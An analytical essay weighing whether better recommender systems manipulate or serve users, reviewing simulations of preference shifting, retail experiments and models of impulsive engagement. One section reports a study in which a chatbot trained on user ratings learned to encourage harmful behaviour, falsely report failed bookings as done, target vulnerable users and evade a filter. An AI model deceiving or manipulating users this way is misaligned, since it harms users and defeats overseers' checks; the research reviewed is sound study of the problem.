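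Russell has also put the political part of the argument more cautiously. In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that theory and simulations suggest recommenders manipulate users through a long process of behaviour change, and that common sense suggests extreme users are more predictable.

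However, a system that maximises clicks benefits more from users with strong tastes than from users who are merely predictable. Someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but provides no clicks. A user who clicks on 60% of posts about one subject and nothing else will provide more clicks, if shown that subject, than a user who clicks on 30% of posts about everything. People with extreme political views may well have strong tastes in political posts, but that is an empirical claim, and common sense is weak evidence for it.

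The argument also requires a long-term objective. A system that optimizes only for click-through on the next item, like the ranker that kept showing woodworking, has no incentive to change its users. Russell's chapter refers to the algorithms' "long-term objective", so the argument is best read as applying to recommenders that have one.

Freitas-Groff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would shift preferences but doubts that this is happening now, because changing people is hard and the gains would be lost in noise and small next to those from showing people what they already like. The point about noise is weaker for a large platform. A rise in the click rate from 50% to 50.1% can be distinguished from chance after roughly two million recommendations in each of two groups, which is not many for a company with billions of users. But that calculation assumes somebody already knows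 which intervention to test. A recommender that is learning has to find it among an astronomical number of possible sequences of recommendations, while the gains from existing tastes are easy to get.

Freitas-Groff also distinguishes changing what people want from telling them what exists. A user who discovers a new YouTube channel may watch all of its videos without any change in taste. The celebrity feud might be another example, but we could not tell from click records alone.

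### Planners and simulated users

Researchers have tested the argument mainly on simulated users, whose tastes they can measure directly. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that nobody intended to plan ahead. A recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by getting better at prediction or by changing its audience, for instance by driving away people who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change the audience "hidden" if the learner would not act on it even with unlimited training. They wanted to know whether a change in the training method could reveal it.

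One of Krueger and colleagues' tests is a game in which cooperating loses an agent half a point now and gains it a whole point in the next round. An agent that learns only from the current round should never cooperate, and under ordinary training such agents almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. Each one still learned only from immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate did better later, so more copies of them survived.

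The simulated news site has several types of user. Showing an article to one type always increases its interest in the article's topic, and users become more or less loyal to the site depending on how much the top article interests them. A small neural network learned to predict clicks. With population-based training it became accurate sooner, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type usually made up the whole audience.

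At a given level of accuracy, population-based training was associated with more drift when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. So in this simulation only the more capable learners exploited the opportunity to change their users, as the argument for harm predicts. Krueger and colleagues say, however, that they built the drift into the simulation. Their experiment shows that a training method can speed up drift, but it does not show whether real readers drift like this at all. They also tried moving learners between separate environments so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple games but failed on the news site.

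Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a system that does plan. They use *user tampering* to mean a recommender's manipulation of its users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. Under their formal definition, a system exploits user tampering if its learned policy would ever make a different recommendation, in the same situation, from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. By this test, the planner in the two-step example tampers and the short-sighted ranker does not. But the planner that introduces people to jazz also tampers, so the formal definition is broader than the ordinary meaning of manipulation.

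In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five kinds of user. A strongly left-wing user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that each post from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance. They describe this as a great simplification of research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation. They then trained a recommender with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each action, and rewarded it for clicks.

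The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. It used about the first quarter of the posts to identify which side the user was on. In the next quarter, it mostly showed posts from the opposite side, which partisans rarely click on. In the second half, it showed posts from the user's own side. For the strongly left-wing user, each right-wing post reduces expected clicks by 0.3, but each later left-wing post can get up to 0.35 more expected clicks. The simulation did not allow the recommender to polarise centrists, and it mostly showed them what they already liked. It also used the three phases on partisans whose profiles were not in its training data.

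A much cruder policy earned similar rewards by recommending the first ten posts at random and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming because training kept converging on manipulation even though a mostly harmless alternative was available. It could also be somewhat reassuring, since a platform in this position would lose little by choosing the alternative.

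### What a penalty for shifting preferences does

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) compares recommenders that plan ahead with short-sighted ones. It represents a user's preferences as a vector $u_t$ and each item as a vector $x_t$. The engagement from an item is $x_t^\top u_t$, which is higher when the two vectors point the same way. Users' preferences initially point at around 130 degrees. Their choices are less random in two other regions, near 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender can get more engagement from users whose preferences move there. Users also drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, an idea from an economic theory of how people choose what to like.

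The experiment scores each recommender in three ways: by the preferences users have at the time, by those they started with, and by those they would have developed with random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues call the last of these "natural" preference shifts. They trained some recommenders on engagement alone and others on the sum of all three scores:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t + x_t^\top u_0 + x_t^\top u_t^{\text{random}}\right]$$

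| Recommender | By current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, all three | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning, all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Planning further ahead amplified the effect of whichever objective the recommender had. With engagement as the objective, planning raised engagement by 31%, but those recommendations had slightly negative value by the users' original preferences. With the broader objective, planning gave the best result of the four.

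Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement from the broader objective as slight. The planner with the broader objective gets 30% less engagement than the other planner, a loss few companies would consider slight, but only about 8% less than the short-sighted engagement ranker.

A platform can't observe its users' preferences directly, so it would have to estimate them. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of past recommendations and choices, and it predicted preferences nearly as well as a method given full information about how the simulated users worked. A planner trained against this model with the broader objective reached a total of 15.52, close to the 16.05 in the table. The method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, which is much harder to supply for real people than for simulated ones.

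Carroll and colleagues chose the setup so that a recommender that planned ahead would manipulate preferences, and they warn that not every real setting works this way. They also note that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice. Russell cited this paper when he told the Senate that simulations suggest recommenders manipulate people, but it supports the weaker claim that they could.

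### Chatbots trained on user feedback

Chatbot companies can train their models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which puts a chatbot in a similar position to a recommender. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried this with simulated users and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards replies the simulated users had rated highly and away from those rated poorly.

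Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to encourage simulated users who wanted support for drug use or violence, and to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and behaved properly with almost everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often missed the change.

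The obvious remedies did not work reliably either. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, reduced the harm only a little. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

This is strong evidence of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its proxy objective in ways that defeat the purpose. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the conversations behind the most striking results lasted a single exchange, and the model exploited weaknesses that users already had. The closest case to a preference shift is one where users ask whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and later rate the chatbot more highly if they did. The model learned to leave out the risks, but Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic. They also found no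 significant increase in harm when they trained over horizons of up to ten steps rather than one or two, though they attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

A milder case soon occurred with real users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered people too much. OpenAI said the update had added a training signal based on users' ratings, which weakened the signal that had been holding flattery in check. The small share of users who tried the new version in a trial had seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt that something was off.

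*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports experiments with about 1,600 people. Talking to a flattering chatbot about a personal conflict made participants more certain that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again. A company that trained a chatbot on return visits would therefore reinforce flattery, even if the system did not plan ahead. In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Kanwal and Tran expect chatbots to gain more influence over people's desires as the systems become more personal and persistent. They point to users who already depend on AI therapists and romantic partners for emotional support.

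### How far ahead do deployed recommenders plan?

Public evidence on this is scarce. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube, Meta and others have led notable work on reinforcement learning for recommendation and that it has significantly improved performance. In 2019, Google researchers tested one such method, SlateQ, on live YouTube traffic. SlateQ estimates the long-term value of a set of recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that Facebook has also built reinforcement learning into its systems. Facebook's published uses include deciding when to send notifications. A reply to Freitas-Groff's post points out that the notification method looks ahead to some extent, but that Facebook's paper doesn't show whether a short-sighted method would have worked as well.

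None of these disclosures shows a recommender that plans over the months it might take for political views or serious interests to change. X's published ranker scores posts one at a time, and Instagram has only recently begun to rank short sequences of videos. Outsiders can't rule out that a platform uses a recommender that plans further ahead. The OECD's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (2025) describes public information about recommenders' effects on users as very limited, and Russell complained to the Senate that the platforms' secrecy made large-scale tests impossible.

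Planning may also happen outside the ranking model, in a process that selects among models that do not themselves plan ahead. In Krueger and colleagues' game, short-sighted learners came to act as if future rewards mattered because a slower process, population-based training, selected among them. Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a feed for a few weeks and keep the one with the most return visits. This selection is far slower than population-based training and compares only a handful of versions at once. But each trial can involve millions of people, and the winning version may have succeeded partly by changing those people.

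### Short-sighted systems shift preferences too

A recommender can shift users' preferences without planning ahead. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction as the planner, only less far. The two-step example shows why. If the feud had a 55% chance of a click today instead of 40%, the short-sighted ranker would also show it first, and the user would be just as hooked by tomorrow. Planning makes a difference only when the item that changes the user would get fewer clicks today than another item.

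This matters for Russell's argument because the harm, though real, may not be specific to planning. If extreme political posts draw more clicks immediately, an ordinary ranker will show them without any long-term strategy, and giving it a longer horizon may change nothing. Better prediction could then shift users' preferences even without planning, by finding such posts more reliably.

People also adapt to a feed in ways the algorithm isn't optimizing for. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* argues that platforms' effects come from both their design and human behaviour, citing American politicians who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. Preventing a recommender from planning ahead would not stop this. As Krueger and colleagues note, a system with no incentive to change people's preferences does not necessarily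 have an incentive to preserve them.

### Which shifts are bad?

Preserving preferences would be a poor goal in any case, because people often change their minds for good reasons. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research suggesting that preferences come in layers, from passing urges to lasting values, that they change with age and circumstances, and that people partly construct them as they act and choose. They also point out that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose. On this view no feed is neutral, and the question is which kinds of influence are acceptable. Their criteria include that people would endorse the change on reflection and that it does not rely on manipulation.

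This is a problem for the "natural" shifts that Carroll and colleagues use as a benchmark. Ideally, they would know how someone's preferences would develop with full knowledge of everything on offer. They use random recommendations as a practical substitute, but a random feed also influences people, probably in a way nobody would choose. Penalizing departures from this benchmark would also make the planner less likely to introduce people to jazz. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback. They claim only that staying close to a few shifts that seem safe should prevent the worst ones, not that they know which shifts are good.

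Judging welfare by the user's own considered judgement is difficult here, because the shift may change that judgement. Someone whom a feed has turned into a jazz lover is glad of it afterwards, but someone it has turned into an extremist is very often glad too. Asking people only afterwards would therefore approve both changes. Asking only beforehand would reject the extremism, but it could also reject tastes that people can't appreciate until they acquire them. A platform could ask at both times and explain how the change came about, so that people could say whether they object to how they were changed as well as to the result. Clicks and watch time don't provide these answers, even if a system adds them up over a long period.

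## The argument that better recommenders serve users better

Many bad recommendations are simple mistakes rather than manipulation. Someone who watches one video about a dripping tap is shown plumbing videos for two weeks, and someone who has just bought a fridge is shown more fridges. The user ignores these suggestions, so the platform gains nothing from them, and a system that predicted engagement better would stop making them. The general argument is that people mostly engage with things they value, so a recommender that gets better at finding what they will engage with also gets better at finding what they value.

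### Fewer mistakes

Suppose that posts vary in how much a user would value them and in how strongly the user would engage with them, and that the two have a correlation of $r$. The system can't observe engagement in advance, so it ranks posts by a prediction, which has a correlation of $q$ with actual engagement. If everything follows a normal distribution, and the prediction carries information about value only through engagement, then the top-ranked post out of $n$ has an expected value of

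$$q \, r \, m_n$$

standard deviations above the average post. Here $m_n$ is the expected highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 2.5 for 100 posts and 3.2 for 1,000.

If $r = 0.4$, engagement is a rather poor guide to value. At that value of $r$, with 1,000 posts to choose from, a system with $q = 0.5$ finds a post 0.65 standard deviations better than average, and a system with $q = 0.7$ finds one 0.91 better. Searching more posts also helps, since going from 100 posts to 1,000 with $q = 0.5$ raises the figure from 0.50 to 0.65. Every gain in capability helps the user, even though the system is clearly misaligned. The same holds for any positive $r$, but if $r$ is negative, every gain harms the user.

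The argument is weakest where it assumes that $r$ is the same among the top-ranked posts as among posts in general. In the four-attribute feed, engagement and welfare rise together at first, but their correlation in effect turns negative as the system nears its limit. So the two sides can agree about most posts and still disagree about the few that a very capable system would pick.

For some products $r$ must be high throughout. On Freadom, an English-learning app for Indian children, engagement consists of practising English, and few parents will object to more of that. *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues) describes a randomised trial with 7,750 students on the app. Personalised recommendations in one section raised engagement by 60% in that section and by 14% across the app.

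The case is less clear for entertainment. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a 2019 essay by Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon (discussed further below), called for better-aligned recommenders. In a comment on the essay, someone who works on Netflix's recommender guaranteed that people would prefer what Netflix and YouTube recommend to a random selection. Another reader was less sure, having tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they took up more time than the reader wanted to spend. Both can be right, because people may prefer each recommended video to a random one and still spend more time watching than they want to.

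### What shoppers gain from personalisation

Online shops offer firmer evidence than feeds, because a purchase costs money and the buyer can send the product back.

In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly and colleagues analysed a large randomised experiment at an online retailer, where some shoppers saw personalised rankings and others saw a uniform order based on bestsellers. Personalisation led people to search more and buy more. More searching could mean that shoppers liked what they found or that they couldn't find what they wanted, so Donnelly and colleagues also estimated a model of how people search. They used it to calculate *consumer surplus*, the difference between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and what the buyer pays for it. They inferred from the rankings that the retailer's objective put some weight on profit, but personalisation still increased consumer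 surplus substantially. Uğurel and Yabe (2026) point out in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* that the gains were uneven across shoppers.

*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports an experiment on nine million consumers at Wayfair, a furniture retailer where Zuber worked. From January 2020 to December 2021, one group saw personalised rankings and the other saw bestseller rankings. People in the personalised group were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. The returns figure is especially useful because buyers decide to return a product after having it at home, which is about as close as shopping data come to a considered judgement.

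Korganbekova and Zuber then compared a stronger and a weaker version of the same recommender. Apple's Safari browser may clear a shopper's browsing history after seven days of inactivity. To imitate this, they retrained Wayfair's algorithm on only the latest seven days of each person's browsing, and its predictions became nearly 50% less accurate. When they simulated how people would shop with the resulting rankings, consumer welfare fell by about 30%, from $25 to $18, and price-sensitive shoppers lost most. In the earlier notation, $W(c', V)$ was higher than $W(c, V)$, with the objective $V$ unchanged.

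The dollar figures depend on a model that infers what people value from what they choose, so someone who buys a sofa on impulse and regrets it after the return deadline counts as satisfied. Furniture is also a favourable case for the argument, because a shop gains little from furniture that customers return.

In shops, at least, a recommender with the wrong objective seems to hurt people only modestly. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) finds that a ranking that targets consumer welfare improves it by 11 cents on average over a random ranking, while another that does not target it improves it by 8 cents. *Welfare Properties of Recommender Systems* simulates recommenders for a video-on-demand service and finds that one designed to maximise profit gives consumers 8% less surplus than those designed to serve them. Halving the accuracy of Wayfair's algorithm cost its simulated shoppers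 far more than 8%. The settings differ too much for a strict comparison, but an accurate system with a slightly wrong objective could plausibly be better for shoppers than an inaccurate one with the right objective.

*Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2020) reports a field experiment in which recommendations created a modest surplus, worth 3.8% of sales. The retailer took two-thirds of it, which left shoppers with savings of about 1.3% of sales.

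There is also a limit to what personal prediction can add, because a good public ranking already captures whatever people agree on. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) models the value of an item as a mixture of quality, which is the same for everyone, and personal taste, with weights $1-\rho$ and $\rho$. If both vary equally and follow normal distributions, the extra value of perfect personalisation over a perfect public ranking is proportional to

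$$\sqrt{(1-\rho)^2 + \rho^2} - (1-\rho).$$

When taste has a weight of 0.1, perfect personalisation adds 0.6% to the gain from the public ranking. When taste and quality have equal weight, it adds 41%. So better personalisation can help users a lot with music or comedy, where taste matters more, but very little with phone chargers.

### When sellers respond

None of these experiments can detect an effect of personalisation on prices, because shoppers in both groups face the same prices.

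*The Personalization Paradox* (Kaye, 2025) estimates the effect of more personalised recommendations using data on hotel bookings from Expedia. If hotels keep their prices fixed, more personalised recommendations increase consumer surplus by an amount equal to 2.3% of booking revenue, or about $0.9 billion in 2013. But a hotel that the system shows mainly to people who already like that sort of hotel has less reason to compete on price. Once hotels adjust their prices, Kaye estimates, they get 4.5% fewer bookings but make 4.9% more profit, and the gain in welfare becomes a loss.

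Carnegie Mellon University's *AI-Driven Personalized Pricing May Not Help Consumers* describes a similar result from a simulation in which sellers set prices with reinforcement learning. Under a common ranking, a seller that cuts its price can move up the list for everyone. Personalised rankings weaken this reward, so the pricing algorithms learned to charge more, and consumers ended up worse off than with the common ranking.

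In the simulation, the personalised system ranks products by how much each consumer would benefit from them, rather than by a bad proxy, but consumers still lose because sellers adapt to the ranking. The argument for benefit therefore holds only if sellers' responses are small or don't undo the gain from better matches. This condition matters less for a feed where posts have no price, although authors adapt to feeds in other ways.

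### Asking people what they want

A recommender that learns only from clicks has to infer anything people want but don't click on, while a more capable one could let them say what they want. Vendrov and Nixon imagined a recommender that lets people describe long-term goals in their own words, such as getting fit or spending more time with friends, and adjusts its suggestions slightly to help. It might show more instructional videos or promote a nearby social event more strongly. They also suggested a monthly summary of how people had divided their time between politics, sport, entertainment and education, with a simple way to request a different mix.

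Platforms have long had ratings and settings for this purpose, but hardly anyone uses them. The Netflix employee who replied to the essay wrote that only a small fraction of subscribers ever rate anything, and that people don't want to work on improving an app that takes up a tiny part of their day. Writing a sentence is much less work than filling in a page of settings. Older recommenders couldn't use a sentence like "I'm training for a 10K and sick of celebrity news", but a language model can apply it to every post it reads.

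Commercial results so far are encouraging, but they mostly measure sales. Columbia Business School reports on research at an online retail platform where generative AI answered shoppers' questions through chatbots and refined their search queries. The share of visits that ended in a purchase rose by as much as 22%. Across all its uses, the AI added about $5 of value per consumer per year. The increase in purchases suggests that shoppers found what they were looking for, but it doesn't show how they felt about it later.

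The 2025 experiment that let participants build feeds around values they chose is closer to what Vendrov and Nixon had in mind. Those feeds were uncorrelated with the engagement ranking, so a platform is unlikely to produce them just by predicting clicks more accurately.

This part of the argument mixes improvements in capability with changes in objective. If a platform uses a request as another clue about what someone will click on, its objective stays the same and the gain comes from capability. A request for woodworking videos, for example, would help even a recommender that ranks purely by engagement. A request to spend less time on the app would not help such a recommender, except perhaps as a sign that the user may leave. To honour that request, the platform has to change its objective, and greater capability can at most make a better objective feasible.

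Uğurel and Yabe's proposal shows how the two can work together. They want recommenders of places and activities to stay silent, or suggest something safer, unless a recommendation is likely to leave the user better off. Under one of their rules, the system recommends an outing only if

$$\Pr[\text{benefit} - \text{travel cost} \ge 0] \ge \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a chosen level of confidence. Another rule compares the outing with the best alternative available and allows only a small expected regret. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 80% and that the system expects a restaurant to be worth 2 points more than the journey costs. If its typical error is 4 points, the chance of a worthwhile trip is only 69%, so it says nothing. If a better model reduces the error to 2 points, the chance is 84% and the user hears about the restaurant. With this objective, the user benefits from every improvement in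 accuracy. Uğurel and Yabe test their rules on simulated travellers, since nobody can observe what a real person would have done without the recommendation.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, was less confident that stated wishes would help. In the discussion under Vendrov and Nixon's essay, he described three ways this could fail. A platform might collect too few considered judgements, so that its model of them gives absurdly high scores to harmful posts unlike any it was trained on. It might collect the judgements from people who disapprove of mindless fun, and spoil the app for everyone who wanted some. Or people might use a plain-language interface to request endless evidence that their political opponents are terrible, and become more polarised than any engagement ranker had made them. Vendrov and Nixon also warned that a system able to reduce anger can increase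 it, and that a company could use knowledge of people's long-term goals to make a product harder to leave.

### How strong was the evidence of harm?

Vendrov and Nixon doubted that better prediction alone would be enough. They thought the big recommenders were maximising numbers "only weakly correlated with what users care about", and in their introduction they blamed the resulting software for addiction, damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation. They estimated that people were spending roughly 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or about 100 million years every year. If aligned recommendations would make that time 1% better, current ones waste the equivalent of a million years of healthy life annually.

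Vendrov and Nixon's 1% was a guess, which they called conservative. It measures how far recommenders fall short of an ideal, so it is compatible with steady improvement. They were fairly optimistic, arguing that aligned recommenders were hard to build rather than unprofitable, and that companies would invest heavily once somebody had shown how to build them. On this view, a more capable industry would eventually serve users better of its own accord, and the reason to work on the problem was to make that happen sooner.

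Shah checked the four links cited for the introduction's list of harms. Two were news articles, which he gave no weight. The third was a paper on what people believe about Facebook's algorithm, which as far as he could see had nothing to do with damaged relationships. The last was about phones and cognitive capacity, and Shah asked why anyone should blame recommenders when the cause could just as easily be email. In a longer comment elsewhere, he added that many of the supposed problems seemed to predate recommender systems.

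One of the essay's two authors replied that he had come to the same view over the past year. In October 2021 the authors added a note to the essay, conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative" but saying that their main argument hardly depended on it. This was reasonable, since that argument was that work on recommenders would teach researchers how to align more powerful AI.

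The concession weakens the argument for harm, but it does little to support the argument for benefit. Shah said he wasn't convinced there was no problem either, and summed up his view as "who knows". He thought armchair theorizing about technology that billions of people use was only slightly better than a monkey throwing darts. That criticism applies equally to the theory that people engage with what they value. Shah said most people he knew either liked these products or were neutral about them, but he didn't claim this was more than anecdote.

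The other disagreement was about planning. Shah held that recommenders do not deliberately plan in new situations, as the AI systems that worry alignment researchers would. Vendrov and Nixon's side answered that a small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning, and that these could take complex and novel sequences of actions towards an objective. Shah replied that most reinforcement learning systems are better understood as repeating what worked in the past, though some of the very largest, such as the game-playing system AlphaZero, may be exceptions.

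Shah's description may well be right, and it was a fair reply to the claim that recommenders are good practice for aligning powerful AI. It is less reassuring about users, because a recommender can hook someone on the celebrity feud just by repeating what worked.

### Does foresight close the gap?

Foresight can also work in the user's favour. Suppose that a feed of sensational posts gets 6 clicks a day from each user but drives away 2% of users daily, while a more worthwhile feed gets 5 clicks and loses 1%. A platform that looks only at today prefers the sensational feed. Over a user's whole stay, though, the sensational feed collects an average of $6/0.02 = 300$ clicks and the worthwhile one $5/0.01 = 500$. If the platform discounts each future day by a factor of $\gamma$, the worthwhile feed wins when

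$$\frac{5}{1 - 0.99\gamma} > \frac{6}{1 - 0.98\gamma},$$

which means when $\gamma$ is above about 0.96. The objective is clicks in both cases, and a longer planning horizon is all it takes to make the platform treat people better.

Donnelly and colleagues suggest that this kind of motive explains why a retailer would adopt rankings that favour consumers. The Netflix employee made the same point about subscriptions: Netflix earns money when people keep paying, however much they watch, so its interests should align with what they want as long as their spending does. The numbers in the example are invented, and if the sensational feed drove away no more people than the worthwhile one, even a far-sighted platform would choose the sensational feed.

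Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar test a different benefit of foresight in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*. A platform that looks ahead has a reason to experiment, because what it learns about a user today will be useful for a long time. They examine whether this incentive leads the platform to discover what people really love.

In their model, a platform shows a user two items at a time, and the user picks one of them or neither. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone, and picking neither is worth 0. Niche items are worth $-1$ to most people, but a small fraction $p$ of users are fans, who value them at $(1-p)/p$, or 999 if one user in a thousand is a fan. Each option's value also varies randomly from one occasion to the next. Users always pick whatever they value most at the time, so they never act against their own interests. The platform counts how often they pick an item.

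One policy always shows two popular items. The other starts with one popular item and one niche item, and updates its estimate of the chance that the user is a fan. It keeps showing the mixed pair until that estimate falls below its starting value, $p$, and then switches permanently to two popular items. When fans are very rare, it switches the first time the user doesn't pick the niche item.

The trial only slightly reduces engagement from ordinary users. They pick something 84% of the time when shown two popular items and 76% of the time when shown a mixed pair, and nine in ten of them see the mixed pair only once. The table shows what the exploring policy achieves relative to the popular-only policy when fans are vanishingly rare. The last column, which follows from the model's formulas, gives the share of fans above which exploring also brings more *engagement*.

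| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility | Exploring raises engagement if fans exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% | never |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% | about 6% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% | about 0.6% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% | about 0.06% |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the exploring policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%. An engagement maximiser does not explore when fans are rare enough, because engagement measures whether someone picked an item, not how much they valued it. Discovering a fan raises that person's chance of picking something from 84% to nearly 100%, and this small gain is the same whether the fan likes the niche item ten times or a thousand times as much as the popular one.

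Almost all of the extra utility goes to the fans. Everyone else gets about 0.3% less than under the popular-only policy, because of the wasted trial. The 53.4% figure therefore depends on a tiny minority who love something hundreds of times more than other people love anything popular, which is hard to believe for videos. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar also ran simulations with a smoother spread of tastes, and with a simpler exploring policy that has no information about how tastes vary. When strong niche tastes were rare, they again found a large gain in utility with a very small loss of engagement.

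People who expect harm can cite two results from this model. First, a gap between engagement and welfare appears even though users know exactly what they like and always choose it. Second, a recommender that plans further ahead never fully closes the gap, because for any planning horizon some tastes are too rare to be worth testing.

But the last column supports the other side. Each time the horizon becomes ten times longer, it becomes worthwhile for the platform to look for tastes about ten times rarer. In this model a longer horizon never lowers average utility, because it either leaves the recommendations unchanged or leads the platform to discover more people's favourites. The engagement maximiser can give users less utility than a policy that explores more, but not less than a more short-sighted version of itself.

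The model also leaves out the strongest consideration on each side. In the model, recommendations can't change what people like, so the platform can't make its users easier to please. Users also come back however good or bad their last session was, so the platform gains no loyalty by helping them find something they love.

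## The view that it depends on why content is engaging

In the model of popular and niche items, users always pick whatever they value most at the time, but real people often don't. They may open an app to check one message, still be scrolling forty minutes later, and wish afterwards that they had gone to bed.

Economists call the preferences they infer from people's choices *revealed preferences*. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) contrasts these with *considered preferences*, meaning what people would choose with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Many users, for example, complain about the tone of online debate but engage with outrage anyway. A recommender trained on clicks learns users' revealed preferences, even though their welfare depends on their considered ones.

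More data would close this gap if people's mistakes cancelled out. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) points out that traditional recommenders rely on this assumption, treating the average error as zero after allowing for who is choosing and what the choice involves. If most mistakes instead favour whatever is tempting, a more accurate system will reproduce them more accurately. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) argues that the problem is not technological, since modern algorithms are already sophisticated and accurate.

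### A well-meaning host

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach. A kind host who takes eating as proof of liking will refill the bowl and make matters worse, though refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine.

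Like this host, the platform in their model aims only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. The model therefore isolates a source of harm that would remain even if a platform stopped pursuing advertising revenue. Even a browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed solely for the user's benefit would have to rely on the same behaviour and could make the same mistake.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe a similar case, a "smart pantry" that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner has been keeping a few small bags of Doritos as a compromise with temptation. The pantry gradually replaces them with large bags, then stocks more large bags. It undoes the compromise because it predicts very well what the owner will eat.

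### Two selves and four numbers

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has two selves. The *impulsive self* reacts only to the item on the screen. The *reflective self* looks ahead, and decides whether to open the app at all. Four numbers describe a session:

- $v$ is the average *value* of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- $q$ is the *span*, the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
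- $p$ is the *moreishness*, the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then goes straight on to the next one.
- $W$ is the *outside value*, what the user would gain by spending the same time on something else.

A session has two phases, and the reflective self is interested only during the first. It loses interest with probability $1-q$ after each item, so this phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. Each item in this phase is worth $v - W$ more than the alternative.

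Once the reflective self has had enough, it would like to leave, but it can act only when the impulsive self isn't hooked. The chance of at least one unwanted item is $p$, of at least two is $p^2$, and so on. The expected number is therefore $p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots = p/(1-p)$. These items are worth nothing to the reflective self, and each costs $W$ in lost time. Adding the two phases gives the expected utility $S$ and the expected session length $T$:

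$$E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the first expression is negative, the reflective self never opens the app, and both utility and session length are zero.

### The same sessions, with different welfare

Suppose that $W = 1$, $v = 2$ and $q = 0.8$, so the reflective self wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. The platform then gets better at lengthening sessions by finding more moreish posts. The table compares the case where the value of an item stays at 2 with the case where moreish posts are also more enjoyable on reflection, so that $v = 2 + 0.8p$.

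| Moreishness $p$ | Average session, in items | Utility if value stays at 2 | Utility if value rises with moreishness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
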